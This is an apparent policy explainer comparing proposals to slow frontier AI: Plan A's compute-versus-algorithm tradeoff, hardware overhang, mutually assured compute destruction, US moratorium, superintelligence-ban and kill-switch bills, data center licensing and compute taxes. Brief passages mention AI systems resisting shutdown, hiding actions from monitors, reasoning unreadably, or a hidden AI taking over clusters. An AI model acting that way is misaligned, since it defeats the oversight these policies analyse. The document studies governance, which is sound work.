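The group also believes that the US government could require pacing today with little setup, though it acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog countered that no existing statute mentions compute allocation and that a new law and its detailed rules would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Even if the process took only two years, a fixed percentage would be much less restrictive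 by the time it applied. After two years of fourfold growth, 5% of the example company's fleet would be 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than the company now uses for all its research.

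## Should a slowdown limit compute or research, and what happens when it ends?

People who want a long international slowdown disagree about what to hold back. The AI Futures Project, which proposed the 70/25 rule, would let the world's stock of chips keep growing under supervision but hold back new algorithms. Some critics, including people who helped with its plan, would restrict chips and let algorithms improve slowly. The choice matters most if the agreement collapses, because governments and companies could then race with whatever chips and ideas had built up by then.

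### Plan A: more chips, fewer new algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, and Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describe the main steps:

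- 2029: After an election campaign about AI, a new US president adopts the plan and makes a deal with China.
- Early 2030s: Companies train larger models in monitored data centers. Both governments raise a ceiling on capability at the same rate.
- Mid-2030s: They stop raising it once AI reaches the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on safety research.
- About 2040: If the AIs have become trustworthy, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

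Companies would have to publish their algorithms and training code, but model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some data would stay secret. Competitors could copy any discovery, so companies would have less reason to pay for research. Regulators everywhere could also see which new techniques looked dangerous.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, defends the preference for chips. It argues that inspectors can count and guard chips, but ideas leak. Extra compute also lets developers use safer, less efficient designs. For example, many current models reason in written text that people can monitor. Governments could ban models that reason in internal numbers that people can't read, and developers could make up the lost performance with more chips.

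A drawback of publishing research is that a secret project could read it too. The co-author estimates that such a project could use 38% of all AI progress under full publication, compared with 7% if researchers and auditors worked in isolation and told outsiders almost nothing.

The plan also prepares for the deal to fail. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own data centers as it left, so that its rival couldn't capture them. Both would then use chips kept in "cold storage", in amounts that reflect the balance before the deal. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles a 2025 proposal by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr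 Wang and Dan Hendrycks under which rivals would sabotage any country's bid to dominate AI, as described in Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*.

### Plans that restrict chips instead

"Plan A*" keeps much of Plan A but reverses its main choice. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute and expect algorithms to keep improving, but much more slowly. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, coined the name after working on Plan A for months. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, this person guessed that the restriction would by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

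The comment gives no calculation, so the estimate is one informed person's judgment. It roughly matches the growth model from Whitfill and colleagues if governments freeze compute completely when superintelligence would otherwise be one or two years away, which is about where Plan A starts. In that model, 15 years under a freeze produce as much progress as 1.1 to 1.8 years at the historical pace, and 30 years produce as much as 1.4 to 2.3. But the model leaves out AIs that do research, and the freeze would gain much less time if they kept improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips.

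Another reader of the announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry. Governments would disperse the engineering teams and destroy many existing AI chips, the factories, the extreme ultraviolet machines inside them and the equipment that makes those machines. This reader thinks rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a broken agreement.

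China's experience makes the lower end of that range plausible. According to press reports quoted in the same discussion, China has been trying to build an extreme ultraviolet machine since about 2019. It finished a prototype in 2025 with help from former ASML employees, and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028. Even if it meets that goal, it will have taken about nine years to develop one kind of machine while the rest of the world's chip industry was still running.

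Dismantling would have an enormous economic cost, since the same factories supply phones and ordinary computers. The proponent replies that Plan A would also frighten investors, and guesses that announcing it would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as the one dismantling would cause. One of Plan A's authors called dismantling "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" but was unsure.

### What builds up during a slowdown

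An overhang is a stock of chips or ideas that people could suddenly put to use once a restriction ends. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would create a dangerous one. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or about 10,000-fold in total. That is close to the current pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, which would compound to about 14,000-fold over ten years. The danger comes from holding algorithms back while chips accumulate. If the deal failed, developers could put AI researchers to work on far more hardware than they would have had in 2030.

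The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The table compares deals that collapse after ten years, with chips, algorithms and speed all set at 1 when the deal begins. The fivefold rule and the growth of chips under Plan A come from Davidson's essay. The other inputs are round numbers for illustration.

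| Deal | Chips | Algorithms in use | Best algorithms known | Speed of an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, data centers survive | 10,000 | 3 | 30 | 625 |
| Plan A, both sides destroy them | 1 | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| Plan A* | 1 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Chip industry dismantled | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |

Plan A builds up both kinds of overhang. Researchers would have published algorithms that regulators then banned, so a country that left the deal could adopt them immediately. In this example, those algorithms give it a tenfold jump, on top of 10,000 times as many chips. Under Plan A*, developers already use the best algorithms they know, and there are no extra chips. The factories would still exist, but making new chips would take months or years, and rivals could notice during that time. Dismantling the industry removes the factories as well.

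The last column counts only chips. If better algorithms speed up research as much as extra chips do, the figures for Plan A and Plan A* would all rise about elevenfold, and the ratio between them would stay the same.

A ban on training that let chipmakers keep expanding would create the same hardware overhang as Plan A, but without the expert-level AIs to help with safety research. Anyone who wants a complete halt therefore has good reason to restrict chip production too.

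The 625-fold figure is almost certainly too high. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to run, more chips won't shorten it to a day. If a tenth of a year's work can't be sped up, the explosion would take at least five weeks, however many chips were available. Five weeks is still too little time for most governments to respond.

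How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Davidson notes that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly cause human extinction has little to lose from a later, faster one. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

### Would the two sides destroy their data centers?

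If both countries destroyed their new data centers, the hardware overhang would mostly disappear, so the case for Plan A depends on whether they would destroy them.

Other countries would have to act quickly if one cheated. A country planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and copy its new models elsewhere before anyone attacked. If inspectors needed several days to notice, or leaders to decide, the cheater might already have won.

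The harder problem is that destroying a cheater's data centers would also hurt the country that ordered it. Davidson points out that nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheater, because it would lose its own data centers in return. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the punishing country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of both economies.

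China would have a particular reason to hesitate before carrying out the threat. In the scenario, China holds 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States holds 35%, but China has 8% of the chips in cold storage and the United States has 80%. Carrying out the threat would take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that a missile launch is obvious to both sides, whereas experts might argue for weeks about whether an AI project was dangerous. A country could also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, such as its economy depending less on AI than its rival's.

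The Plan A co-author replies that the locations are meant to make the data centers easy to destroy. Neither country could defend data centers next door to its rival, so each would prefer to wreck its own and withdraw, and no bombing would be needed. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a war over the sites, but it doesn't give a leader who discovers cheating a reason to start the process. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, which few governments would accept.

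### Could better algorithms make chip limits useless?

Plan A* depends on superintelligence continuing to require specialized chips. If somebody published a method for training it on ordinary hardware, neither chip limits nor inspections would help much. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks somebody will probably publish such a method unless governments restrict the research itself.

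The record so far suggests slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word, with a two- to threefold gain in efficiency, and five other well-known improvements with less than 1.5-fold combined. These are only a few of the techniques developers use, but they suggest that large gains that need little compute are rare. A reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* on LessWrong makes a similar point about sudden architectural advances that work with far less compute than the frontier uses.

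A chip shortage might change that record, because researchers who can't get more chips have a stronger motive to look for methods that need fewer. Those methods would help a hidden project most. Davidson suggests favoring algorithms that work well only at large scale and designing approved software to run badly on other people's hardware. Both would help, but regulators would have to know in advance what each line of research would lead to.

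Plan A has a version of the same problem, since it calls for publishing whatever researchers find. Even ordinary computers could eventually matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, tradable quotas or redesigned chips would be options under the plan if consumer hardware production were heading for about twice its current level. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

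### Does a hidden cluster matter more when chips are scarce?

A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could do the same work however much compute others owned, but its share of the world's compute would vary widely. One of Plan A's authors estimates that the world total in the scenario is about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the cluster would have 0.05%. After the scenario's 100-fold growth in the early 2030s, it would have about 0.0005%. If governments instead dismantled the industry and left a million H100-equivalents in use, it would have 10%.

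The AI Futures Project objects to dismantling compute mainly because a hidden project could then get far ahead of everyone else. In a world with few chips, such a project might improve its algorithms 10- to 100-fold over a decade while negotiations dragged on, and end up close to superintelligence with no rival close to its level. Under Plan A, the rest of the world would have much better AI than the hidden project and could defend itself.

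The proponent of dismantling replies that neither government would try a secret project if both were frightened enough to blow up their own factories, and that spies would probably find the project anyway. A hidden AI would also have to build its own giant clusters and large robot workforce, which others would notice, whereas under Plan A it could try to take over existing ones. Another reader doubts that fear would prevent cheating, because each country could still gain power by secretly going a little beyond the agreed limit.

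The proponent also claims that most AI chips fail after about five years, so a hidden project would slowly run out of them. The low replacement rate at a US supercomputing center suggests that the chips last much longer.

A hidden cluster probably matters more when chips are scarce. The risk is smaller if governments act early, while the models a hidden project would start with are still far from automating AI research. It is also smaller under Plan A*, which leaves many more legitimate chips in use than dismantling would.

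### Can governments hold back ideas?

The scenario gives an example of how Plan A would restrain research. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let AI models pick up new skills after release. American regulators think it's too dangerous, and Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree to a ban.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying each other's compute. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. This author thought publication and deterrence would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to handle each case as it came.

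The reader who favors dismantling doubts that regulators could keep up even with good procedures. The reader imagines an Indian company that releases a slightly smarter model and publishes a vague paper about it. Foreign companies copy the method before the American regulator has finished asking questions, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. This reader expects such rules to slow progress by no more than half, and trusts governments much more to control chips and factories.

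Publication may not weaken the incentive to do research as much as the authors hoped. A company could still profit from being first, and many researchers like to publish. The AI Futures Project's Romeo Dean has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, not transparency.

Secrecy is the other way to restrain ideas. Governments have long restricted what experts may publish about nuclear weapons and military radar. But US export controls on cryptography failed in the 1990s, and AI research is more like cryptography because it spreads as text and code that thousands of people can use. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's models were safe.

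### Which limit should come first?

The Plan A co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future with a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% with a crude slowdown enforced by compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. The first two estimates are for a good version of one approach and a poor version of the other. A carefully run Plan A* could also exempt safety research from its limits, but the co-author gives no estimate for that version.

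The same article cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, which is a strong reason to consider what each plan would leave behind.

Davidson leans toward limiting hardware first because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments found they couldn't make the new algorithms safe, they could allow more chips and go back to older, easily monitored designs. If they started with Plan A and then found they couldn't detect cheating within days, they would have to destroy data centers and factories that their economies had come to depend on. Starting with chip limits would mean less AI help with safety research in the early years, but that seems worth accepting until governments have shown they can detect violations and shut down large clusters quickly.

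## What would moratoriums and licenses for data centers do?

A government can restrict hardware without a treaty by refusing to permit new data centers. Hundreds of American cities and counties have paused construction, and a bill in Congress would stop it nationwide. Existing chips would keep running, though, and total compute could still grow if owners replaced them with more efficient ones.

### The federal construction bill

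Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in March 2026. Sanders said its aim was to slow the advancement of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). A site would count as an AI data center if it met either of two tests:

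- Its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid.

The second test doesn't mention AI, so it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather research. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so an owner couldn't get below 20 MW by splitting a campus into separate buildings. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, 20 MW would power about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

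The moratorium would begin on the day the bill became law. Nobody could start building or upgrading an AI data center, and work already under way would have to stop. Stopping existing work would make a big difference, because a ban on new projects alone would let the data centers already being built open. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) estimate that 33.8 GW of data centers are due to open in 2027 in the 20 busiest states, and that builders have started on about three-quarters of it. If all of that were for AI, it would hold at least 25 million H100-equivalents, more than chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

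To lift the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release
- AI's economic gains benefit workers, partly through policies that prevent job losses
- new AI data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, and create union jobs
- affected communities can reject a data center

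One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. It's hard to see how any law could ensure all of this. But the conditions matter less than they seem, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries would qualify at first, so the ban would apply to allies as well as rivals. The ban would limit how much of the halted construction could move abroad.

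The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. It would publish quarterly reports on each data center's water use, energy use, emissions, noise and jobs, but the bill doesn't require it to count chips or find out what they compute. The bill also sets no fines.

Congress has done little with the bill. Legisletter's bill tracker entry, *S. 4214* (2026), listed no cosponsors in April 2026, a month after the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), carried by PBS. Democrats won both chambers in November, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

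### Bills that would stop models

Sanders introduced a second bill in September 2026, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, that targets AI development directly. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on developing advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

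Each of the two Sanders bills would allow what the other restricts. The construction ban alone would let developers keep training models at existing sites. A single training run using all of Colossus 2 could reach 10^25 FLOP in under four hours. The pause on development would make that run illegal, but companies could keep building data centers and use all the new chips for training when the pause ended.

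The permanent ban's definition of superintelligence is a problem. The sponsors' summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Current models match skilled people on many technical tasks, so a regulator could argue that the ban applies to them. The alternative test, whether a system can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, describes the danger better but is much harder to measure.

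Two other bills, both from July 2026, would let federal officials suspend particular models in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

| Bill | What it stops | When it applies | How long it lasts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading AI data centers | From enactment | Until Congress lifts it | None specified |
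| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing models above 10^25 FLOP; superintelligence permanently | From enactment | Pause lasts until the new department sets rules | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Training, release or internal use of a named model | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | $10 million a day per violation; 10 years in prison |
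| AI Kill Switch Act | Release and possibly internal use, but not training | After a serious incident | No limit given | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, and no court could block the first 45-day order. The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for harm of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It also covers cases where an AI system resists shutdown or hides what it is doing from monitors. But officials could act only after an incident, and even then they couldn't stop the company from training a successor.

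Neither bill would slow AI in ordinary times. The Kill Switch Act also covers only models that would cost more than $100 million in compute to develop at prevailing prices. A dollar buys roughly 30% more compute each year, so in five years a model could use 3.7 times as much compute as one at the threshold today and still be exempt. Treaty drafters want their compute thresholds to fall as algorithms improve, but the amount of compute this bill exempts would rise unless officials changed the threshold in their annual review.

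The bills might also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own orders the only way to suspend a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly provided otherwise. The Kill Switch Act contains no such provision. Congress could fix this with a short amendment.

### Local moratoriums

Cities and counties have moved much faster than Congress. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported in June that they had adopted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, most of them in 2026. Some have since expired. The newsletter article *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble* (Interconnected) counts 183 moratoriums in force, up from 55 in April 2026, along with statewide pauses in New York and Texas.

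Voters mostly support moratoriums and licenses for data centers. By the day after the November 2026 elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and 46 results favored tighter controls (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

Governments that pause or ban data centers mostly cite local concerns. Boise's mayor proposed a ban on "mega data centers" because of their demand for electricity, water and land, although no one had applied to build one there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027 to study land use. Memphis, home of Colossus 2, listed concerns including backup generators and vibration. Its council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium and then passed a 135-day one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that governments increasingly act before anyone proposes a project, to gain time to write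 rules. A developer that brings its own power supply and recycles its water could satisfy many of these governments without building any less compute.

The bans have barely slowed construction so far. SemiAnalysis checked each project and found that developers plan about 21 GW in areas with local moratoriums, but only 2.3 GW, across three projects, is likely to be delayed. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares that 2.3 GW with the 38 GW due to open in 2027. Most of the moratoriums don't cover the project's site, don't cover a permit it still needs, or expire too soon to delay it. Developers can also choose among thousands of other counties and cities. Still, 2.3 GW would power more than 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

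State governments could do much more. Barkin and colleagues expect 62.2 GW of new US capacity in 2028, and builders haven't started on most of it. SemiAnalysis calls a prolonged permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to the buildout. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, expects pauses in some of the largest markets but not the end of the boom.

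A pause can even help established builders. In August 2026, the governor of Texas halted power approvals for data centers while the state audited the applicants. The applicants had asked for 475 GW, more than five times the state grid's peak demand. Existing operators welcomed the audit because it could remove speculators from the queue, according to Data Center Richness' *5 Notable Data Center Links, Aug 8 2026* (2026).

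### More compute from the same power

Suppose a government went further than a pause and permanently capped the total power that data centers could draw. Compute could still grow, because

compute = power × compute per unit of power

If chips do 40% more per watt each year and owners always use the latest ones, a fixed power supply supports about 5.4 times (1.4^5) as much compute after five years. That rate is close to the recent trend. According to Epoch AI's figures for the largest sites, compute has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) and power every ten months (2.3-fold). These figures imply that compute per watt has grown about 43% a year, which would give almost six times as much compute from the same power after five years.

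Few owners would replace every chip every year. The table uses the 40% rate and also shows a slower schedule, in which owners each year replace the chips that use a fifth of their power capacity.

| Years under a power cap | All chips replaced every year | One-fifth replaced every year | No chips replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 1 |

Colossus 2, for example, could go from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to nearly 8 million without drawing any more power.

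A cap on power would still slow frontier AI considerably if it covered every site. In the growth model from Whitfill and colleagues, if compute grew 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every two years, compared with every seven months historically. The slowdown would be smaller if AI researchers can make up for scarce chips, and it would come later if frontier developers outbid other users for existing chips.

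S. 4214 might prevent this growth, because it bans upgrades as well as construction. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones probably counts as an upgrade. It is less clear whether replacing a broken chip with a newer model does. The ban would be difficult to enforce, because a site can swap all its chips without changing how much electricity it uses. The Energy Department's inspectors would need an inventory of the chips at each site, which the reports required by the bill don't include.

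### How a license would work

A license would let large data centers operate as long as their owners followed certain rules. A company that wanted to build a 200 MW site would first apply to a federal agency, with details of its chips, power supply and expected customers. The agency would check that the site was secure, since anyone who stole a model's weights could run it beyond the reach of regulators. Once the site opened, its operator would regularly report how much compute each large customer used and for what kind of work. It would also have to show it could shut down a cluster quickly. If the operator broke the rules, the agency could order a shutdown or withdraw the license.

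The size threshold for a license would work better in H100-equivalents or FLOP/s than in megawatts. A 25 MW site holds about 25,000 H100-equivalents at a kilowatt each, but if performance per watt rose 40% a year, a site with the same power could hold about 134,000 after five years and still need no license. Power is easier to measure from outside, so a law could set both limits and require a license for any site that exceeded either.

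Workload reports would have to come from developers as well as site operators. A cloud company knows how many chips a developer is renting, but it often doesn't know whether the developer is using them to train a model or to run one.

A federal agency would be better placed than a city to judge AI risks. City councils rarely have the expertise, and a developer rejected by one city can apply in another. Local governments could keep their say over land, water and noise.

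None of the bills would create this kind of license, but several contain parts of one.

| Part of a license | Closest provision in a bill |
|---|---|
| Size trigger for sites | 20 MW in the Moratorium Act, for sites with dense racks or liquid cooling; 25 MW in Senator Warner's data center bill |
| Security checks | Government testing of models in Warner's second bill, but no checks on sites |
| Workload reporting | None for sites; developers would file plans under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
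| Ability to shut down | AI Kill Switch Act, for companies that offer frontier models |
| Permission to operate | A charter for developers under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

The law firm King & Spalding describes Senator Mark Warner's two bills in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would make every data center of 25 MW or more, whether or not it ran AI, report its electricity use, water use and backup power. New sites would have to report at least 180 days before opening. The bill would also deny a tax break to AI data centers without a green-building certificate. Fines for misleading reports could reach $100,000 a day. A full year of fines at that rate would total about $37 million, or 0.1% of what Amazon's New Carlisle site has cost so far.

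Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. The agency could recommend fixes but couldn't delay the release or require changes. King & Spalding calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The firm doesn't expect either bill to pass in its current form before the session ends.

Some earlier and narrower proposals come closer to a license. *RTFB*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, summarizes a model bill from 2024 that combined permits, hardware monitoring, a dedicated federal agency and emergency powers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, would prefer no data centers on federal land. In case Congress allows them, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* recommends public ownership, local approval, monthly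 reports and renewable power around the clock. It also recommends reserving the sites for public research outside the "bigger is better" approach to AI, which would keep frontier developers out, though they could still build on private land.

### Objections and replies

Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that companies need to be held accountable. A pause on construction doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an accident. Supporters of S. 4214 reply that the pause would allow time to write strong federal rules, according to Noor in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill ties the end of the moratorium to federal review of AI products, so its sponsors aren't offering it as a replacement for oversight. The Brookings criticism applies better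 to local moratoriums, which can end without any new rules on AI.

A construction freeze would also make compute scarcer for people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. In August, leading AI companies were already tightening usage limits because they were short of compute. The effect on other users is a good reason to prefer a limit on development, even though it is harder to inspect. Casar emphasizes that the superintelligence bill wouldn't pause all AI systems.

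Builders would probably challenge a federal freeze in court. In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to construction around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. S. 4214 would be harder to defend than the Tahoe halt because it has no end date and would stop half-finished projects on which companies have already spent billions. A moratorium with a fixed term and an exemption for nearly finished sites would be legally safer, but it would let more compute come online.

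Several employees of AI companies support the superintelligence bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a more measured approach. Others, including some in the industry, oppose any mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that prefer voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the concern that foreign developers would catch up during the pause. To prevent that, the bill relies on export controls and on international agreements that diplomats would still have to negotiate after the pause began.

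## What would a tax on compute or tokens do?

A tax would let companies keep building data centers and training models, but at a higher price. Most of the AI taxes that American politicians and investors proposed in 2026 are too small to slow AI noticeably, and few are meant to. Even a 50% tax on compute would delay the growth of compute by only about four months unless the rate kept rising.

### Taxing chips or taxing tokens

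*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes taxes on stocks from taxes on flows. A stock tax is a tax on capital a company owns, such as chips and data centers. A flow tax falls on what the chips produce, such as tokens or other AI services, and is a tax on consumption if it applies only to final users.

A tax on owning chips makes training, experiments and inference more expensive, as well as every use of those chips unrelated to frontier AI. A tax on the tokens a company sells falls on its customers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a token tax misses most of the training that produced the model. A token tax could even shift chips toward development, since a developer with fewer customers has more chips to spare for research, though less income to buy new ones.

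Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax final services as long as people remain the main consumers in the economy. They would exempt AI development and business use, because taxing those discourages productive investment. That makes sense for raising revenue, which is all their paper analyzes. A tax meant to slow frontier AI would need nearly the opposite design, taxing development and exempting ordinary use.

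### Pricing the harm

A corrective tax is meant to change behavior, and its rate equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to other people. If a ton of smoke does $40 of damage to a factory's neighbors, a tax of $40 a ton gives the owner a reason not to emit any ton that is worth less than $40 to the factory.

Setting a compute tax to match the expected harm to other people requires an estimate of that harm, and nobody has one for frontier AI. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $110 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. Suppose the run adds a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, so the tax should be about 9% of the run's cost. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the tax should be about 900%. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than this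 factor of 100.

The harm also depends on what a run is for, but a tax per FLOP applies the same rate to a weather model and a hacking model. Faivre and Cen accept that a uniform rate may be the best available approximation. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that the right rate could even be negative, because people who build and use AI chips also benefit others, for example by making later chips cheaper. But Albrecht distrusts such arguments, whether for a tax or a subsidy, because people can assert that AI is wonderful or deadly and set the rate to match.

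A tax also lets a rich company pay and continue. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat it as a fee for permission, which is a particular problem when the harm is irreversible. A cap is safer than a tax if a single training run could cause a catastrophe.

### The 2026 proposals

*Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) and *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describe most of the proposals in the table.

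| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar's bill | Value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever yields more | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs program |
| Sen. Ron Wyden's plan | Gross receipts of US data centers | Low single-digit percentage | Undecided; Wyden's priority is people hurt by AI's economic effects |
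| Sen. Elizabeth Warren's proposal | Energy used by data centers | Not specified; bigger sites pay more | Health care, jobs and other social spending |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas's bill | Electricity used by data centers above 1 MW | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup, infrastructure |
| Investor Mark Cuban's levy | Tokens from commercial providers | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Reducing federal debt |
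| Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill | Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 50%, once | Public ownership |

Casar's bill would charge companies the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue. He told *The New York Times* that it uses two measures so that companies can't escape the tax by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. The revenue measure would usually apply, because the token measure is higher only if a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, for instance because it gives many of them away.

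It isn't clear whether the bill would apply to a developer's own research. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to tokens that companies sell. *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, refers to tokens processed, which could include tokens a company's AI agents use for research. The summary also mentions exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses.

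Cuban's levy would exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, according to Digital Today. Because the levy is a fixed amount per token, it would add a larger percentage to the price as tokens got cheaper. The average price US businesses pay fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). A levy of 50 cents per million tokens would have added 43% to the March price and 74% to the September price. Cuban expects the levy to raise $10 billion a year, according to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. At that rate, raising $10 billion would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

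Most of these proposals are meant to raise money. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which sets out Wyden's plan, says it "will not end data center development". Warren, quoted in Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*, wants America to stay competitive in the AI race. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. Cuban also hopes to make AI companies more efficient. None of the six proposals is designed to slow gains in frontier capability.

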